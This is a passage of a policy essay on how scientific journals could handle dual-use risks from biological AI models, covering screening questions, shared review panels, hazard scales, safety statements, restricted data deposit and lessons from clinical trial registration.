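The least burdensome proposal is to add a few yes-or-no questions to the submission form. The National Academies give two examples from the workshop: whether a model enables de novo synthesis (making something from scratch), and whether the work could increase virulence. A "yes" to any question would trigger a deeper review, and all other papers would go straight to ordinary peer review. Supporters compared this to a duty many biologists already accept, depositing genetic sequences in GenBank before a journal will publish their paper.

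The questions would take authors a few minutes and would mostly catch people who had never thought about misuse, like Sean Ekins before his exercise with toxic molecules. But the antibody team could truthfully answer no to both examples, because its model doesn't generate anything and predicts immune escape, not virulence. A journal would need to add a question about immune escape, and each added question makes the form longer. The wording also affects the workload, because if the form asks whether a model "could" help someone cause harm, a cautious author of almost any protein model will say yes.

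Authors may also not know what should worry them. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan and a founding member of the NSABB, told the workshop that he hadn't heard of the Biological Weapons Convention until he joined the board. An author with the same gap in knowledge would answer no in good faith. Journals could avoid this problem by asking for facts instead of judgements, such as whether the team trained its model on viruses that infect people and whether it will release the weights. Authors can answer these questions without security training, and editors can check the answers against the manuscript.

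### A panel that publishers share

Screening questions help only if someone can assess the papers they flag. Richard Sever told the workshop that bioRxiv and medRxiv needed more resources for this and "a process for knowing what is something we should worry about". Developers have the same problem. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and hosts biological AI models, said it had been difficult to find guidance on releasing them.

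Workshop groups suggested an advisory body that would give consistent guidance on individual cases, according to the National Academies. They gave the example of a working group from several US government agencies, but publishers could also pay for their own panel.

Editors often have to find advisers for each case. Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described how *Science* handled a paper on gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. The editor, Barbara Jasny, had no specific policy to follow. She consulted several experts, including federal law enforcement, and decided to limit what the journal published. An editor at *Nature* gave similar thought to a paper on making opiates in yeast and decided against any limits. Oye thought this case-by-case approach was "not a bad way of doing it" if editors and authors were trustworthy. A shared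 panel would offer expert advice to editors who don't know whom to call.

It could also recognise a manuscript that one journal had rejected when a second journal sent it in. Editors would then no longer have to decide whether to break confidentiality to warn a colleague.

The workload looks manageable. If the participating journals received a million manuscripts a year and referred them at the American Society for Microbiology's rate of four in 10,000, the panel would get 400 cases. At ten hours of expert time each, they would take 4,000 hours, the work of two or three full-time staff. Questions about AI would probably raise the referral rate, but even five times as many cases would need only about a dozen people.

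A shared panel could also make the same mistake at every journal it advised. An author turned down by an overcautious editor can now try another journal, but an overcautious panel might close off every option. This is a realistic worry, because James Diggans found that the most cautious reviewers of his team's paper had the most influence. Publishers could reduce the danger by leaving the decision to each editor, giving authors the panel's reasons in writing and letting them appeal to different experts. Few editors would want to publish against the panel's advice, though, so an appeal would need a real chance of changing that advice.

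Choosing a host for such a panel is also difficult. A US government panel could use classified information, which the editors of the mousepox paper lacked. But authors in other countries might not trust it, and some workshop participants wanted international collaboration to avoid guidelines centred on the United States. WHO would be a more neutral host, and its 2025 meeting called for publishers to assess risks more consistently.

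### An agreed scale of information hazards

Panel members would need a common vocabulary for information hazards, and Diggans also wanted one. He said that his company had started with a standard framework for rating computer security weaknesses, but that the framework did not fully capture the risks of computational biology.

The National Academies report that a majority of participants suggested that an authoritative working group write such a framework. The group would study how other fields and countries handle similar problems. It would then start with the most dangerous activities, computational work that meets the definitions of DURC or PEPP, and move on to lower levels of risk.

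Each level could carry an "if-then" commitment. One participant's example was that if a model can design a novel pathogen with high fidelity, experts must review it before publication. Some participants also asked for real examples of computational research that is safe to release and research that is not. These may help editors more than another definition, because editors can compare a new manuscript with cases experts have already judged.

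A scale could show whether reviewers disagree because they tolerate different amounts of risk, although it won't change how much they tolerate. If two reviewers both put the antibody model on the third level but only one would publish it, they differ over how much risk to accept, and the editor can settle that. If one puts it on the first level and the other on the fourth, they probably disagree about what the model can do, and testing it might help.

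A scale would also go out of date. Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant who moderated one of the sessions, said that even perfect guidelines might not apply for long because the technology changes so fast. A fixed date for revision would help, but the experts would have to meet again every year or two. Journals would also need to keep the highest ratings confidential, since a malicious reader could use public labels to find those papers.

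### A safety statement for the riskiest models

*AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, August 2024) called for laws requiring an independent evaluation of certain biological AI models before release. The proposal was aimed at governments, but journals could adopt a weaker version without waiting for legislation. They could require any paper presenting a high-risk model to state which dangerous capabilities were tested for, who ran the tests and what the results were.

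Bloomfield and colleagues wanted to cover only two kinds of model, so that most research would be unaffected:

- models trained on very large amounts of biological sequence or structure data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations
- models trained with less computing on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread

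The first threshold is so high that AlphaFold 3 would fall short of it by a factor of about 725. The second would probably cover the antibody model if the team had measured immune escape in its own laboratory, but it would not cover an equally accurate model trained on public data. A journal might do better to ask for a statement from anyone whose model predicts or designs the traits of human viruses.

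The tests would look for capabilities like those that Pannu and colleagues later listed, using harmless proxies where a direct test would be dangerous. Evaluators would also need to consider how users might modify the model after its release. Within weeks of Evo's release, other scientists trained it further on a benign family of the viruses its developers had excluded. A statement that covers only the original model could therefore be out of date within a month.

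A journal's rule would apply to authors in any country, whereas a US law might not. Of the 59 publications about biological models examined in the 2024 article, 42 percent had no author in the United States. But a law could apply to companies that never submit a paper.

Bloomfield and colleagues argued that a law was needed because voluntary assessment would not be enough, given that academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers lack expertise in biosecurity and no standard tests exist. These problems would also weaken a statement that authors write themselves. A small team could run one easy test and declare its model safe. The statement would still give reviewers something specific to question, and "we did not test this" would be useful for an editor to know. Journals could accept that answer for a year or two while specialists develop better tests. They should probably keep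 some results confidential, because a published ranking of models by their ability to predict immune escape would help someone who intends harm choose one.

### Deposit rules for sensitive data

Journals usually tell authors to make their data public. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes restricting a small part of that data. It sorts new biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), describes the levels.

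| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below. This covers the vast majority of biological data, which would stay unrestricted |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes, including people |
| 2 | Traits such as host range and environmental stability, for virus families likely to cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | How virus families likely to infect people spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment |
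| 4 | What makes variants spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics |

Controls would get stricter at each level. The simpler tools include hardware keys for logging in, limits on how much a user can download and hidden marks that help trace a leaked file. The most sensitive data would stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved scientists can run code on the data but can't take it away. Staff would check results before releasing them, and the weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data would remain inside. OpenSAFELY in England already lets researchers work with health records this way, but such systems have not yet been proven for training large AI models.

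A journal would need to change its deposit rule to match. Authors would deposit data at the top levels in a controlled repository and give the journal an accession number, which shows that the repository has the files. Journals already make similar exceptions. Valda Vinson told the workshop that authors can withhold information that identifies patients or reveals where endangered species live. Staff at some repositories could also help direct data to the right place. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a general research data repository, said its curators check every submission and refer authors elsewhere if the data need controlled access.

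This proposal would take effect before anyone else had trained a model on the data. It could also give developers less reason to withhold a model's weights later, because users couldn't get the data needed to make the model dangerous.

The first level might cause the most inconvenience. It could include new genome sequences from any virus that infects animals, plants or people, which authors now routinely put in GenBank. According to *Limiting open science?*, the GISAID database already asks users of its influenza and COVID-19 sequences to identify themselves and agree not to republish them without permission. Some scientists say these terms have made it harder to understand new variants, while others think they encourage laboratories to share data sooner. Other large databases let people download sequences anonymously, so restrictions at one repository leave gaps. Journals would have to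 agree on where authors may deposit sequences.

According to the companion paper, more than 100 researchers endorsed, in connection with the 2025 Asilomar meeting, the general idea of controlling data to prevent harmful uses of AI. The five levels are a smaller team's attempt to put that idea into practice. By that account, Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) overstates support for the levels when it reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework.

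#### What would happen in an outbreak?

Controls on virus data could do the most harm at the start of a pandemic. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia applied the proposed framework to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus bound to human cells. Vaccine developers used such data to choose their candidates before WHO declared a pandemic in March. Many of those studies might have fallen into the framework's third or fourth level.

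Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommended that expert panels be able to lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and a panel might not have met in time. One solution would be to reverse the default for newly discovered human pathogens, leaving the data open until a panel decided to restrict them. That would avoid the delay, but restricting the data later wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

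The proposal also rests on an assumption that may be wrong. It gives the highest levels to laboratory measurements of what viruses do, on the view that a model is unlikely to learn this well enough from genetic sequences alone. It acknowledges that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences and calls the levels hypotheses that need testing. Journals could therefore begin with the top level, where the potential harm is greatest and the fewest authors would be affected, and wait for evidence before adding the others.

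### Credit for work that few people can read

Workshop participants noted that scientists get no professional reward for withholding a result or raising concerns about someone else's work, and that many institutions discourage projects that may never lead to a paper.

Managed access brings researchers little academic credit. A University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion and tenure committees writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that these committees reward publications, open code and open weights. It took years to persuade them to value open-source software, and most still wouldn't value a restricted release as highly. A university team that restricts its model may pay to host it and get less recognition than a team that posts its weights for free.

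Gibson suggested that researchers could formally register a risk analysis with a funder, an institution or a preprint server. Registration would serve as a safety check and give researchers something to put on their CVs. A journal could also publish a short, citable notice that experts had reviewed a piece of restricted work, while a steward such as IBBIS held the files. Societies could offer prizes. Some participants mentioned "bug bounties", which software companies pay to people who report security flaws.

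These ideas would cost little, but they could reward the wrong behaviour. A scientist with a weak result could exaggerate its danger and claim credit for withholding it, and a promotion committee couldn't read the work to check the claim. A generous prize might even attract people to hazardous projects. To avoid this, journals and societies could reward a careful risk assessment or a well-run access scheme, however dangerous the work turned out to be. Independent reviewers would need to see the withheld work in confidence before anyone received credit.

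### Would joint action change what scientists do?

Authors can avoid a rule that only one journal adopts, so most of these proposals would work better if many journals acted together. Medical editors tried this in September 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its member journals would publish clinical trials only if the researchers had entered them in a public registry. The editors wanted to make it harder to hide trials with disappointing results. Trials that began recruiting in July 2005 or later had to be registered before the first patient joined, and earlier trials had until 13 September 2005.

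Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran the US government's registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, counted 13,153 registered trials on 20 May 2005 and 22,714 on 11 October, a rise of 73 percent in less than five months. By April 2007 the registry held more than 40,000 trials, according to the ICMJE's own review of the policy.

The editors' rule was probably the main cause of the jump, because registrations rose around the editors' deadline and before Congress widened the legal duty to register in 2007. A lawsuit also put pressure on drug companies, as New York's attorney general had sued GlaxoSmithKline in 2004 for concealing trial results. But registration didn't guarantee good practice. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues checked 323 trials that leading journals published in 2008 and found that only 147 (46 percent) had been registered before the trial ended, with a clearly stated main outcome. Another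 89 had no registration at all, so journals were not enforcing the rule consistently.

Dual-use research differs from clinical trials in ways that make a similar success less likely. Editors can usually tell whether a paper reports a trial, but they have no agreed test for a dangerous model. A trial registry already existed in 2005, whereas repositories and evaluators for sensitive biology are still scarce. Registering a trial took little work and did not stop anyone from publishing the results, while some of these proposals would restrict what authors can share. Drug companies also wanted papers in leading medical journals to help persuade doctors to prescribe their products, but many AI developers can attract users without publishing in a journal.

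The comparison works best for rules that require something an editor can easily check, such as an accession number for restricted data. Some workshop groups discussed a closer equivalent, in which researchers would register computational projects and assess their risks before starting. Participants didn't settle whether universities or a new outside body should run the register, or how to include people who work outside institutions. They suggested that funders or journals could require registration. Unlike a trial registry, the register would have to keep some entries private, since a public list of hazardous projects would be useful to an attacker.

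### Is publication too late?

Sever told the workshop that journals can and should be gatekeepers for information that should not spread widely. Imperiale thought the publication stage was "way too late in the process" to stop such work. He said most people who review papers for these risks don't really know what the concerns are. He wanted researchers to get training before they begin and to test their own plans by thinking like an attacker.

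Sever and Imperiale disagreed less than this suggests. Sever also wanted funders and researchers to look for problems much earlier, and Imperiale supported several layers of imperfect checks, which could include journals. Vinson, who works for a journal, called journals the last step and said risk assessment and access controls needed to come before submission. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much a journal should do when earlier checks have failed or never happened.

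The Bio Funders Compact, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched in 2024, encourages governments, foundations and investors to review biosafety and biosecurity before funding a project. Its founding signatories include the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Jaime Yassif said such reviews can catch risks before research begins, especially outside the United States.

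But people at each stage could give good reasons why someone else should take the lead. Patangay thought funders were less able to assess a model than the people building it. Imperiale said those people are often too optimistic to see the risks. Gibson didn't want researchers to be responsible for running a tiered-access system and pointed to universities, some of which are setting up networks of data curators. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected government funders to ask research institutions for guidance, because the funders might lack the expertise or motivation to write it themselves. If each group waits for a better-qualified one to act, a journal editor may still be the first person to ask about misuse.

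Early checks also can't account for every result. The researchers who altered the mousepox virus in 2001 were trying to make mice infertile and didn't expect to make the virus deadlier. Likewise, a team may not discover what its AI model can do until after training it. A journal reviews the finished work, so it can catch risks that a funder couldn't have foreseen, but by then the authors may have already posted the model online.

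Journals could combine the two approaches by adapting the trial registration rule. They enforced that rule at the end of a project, but researchers had to comply before recruiting their first patient. If leading journals required a risk assessment dated before a model's release, university teams would have a strong reason to do one early, and editors would not have to judge the danger alone. Companies that don't want a journal paper could ignore the requirement, so funders, investors or governments would have to impose it on them.
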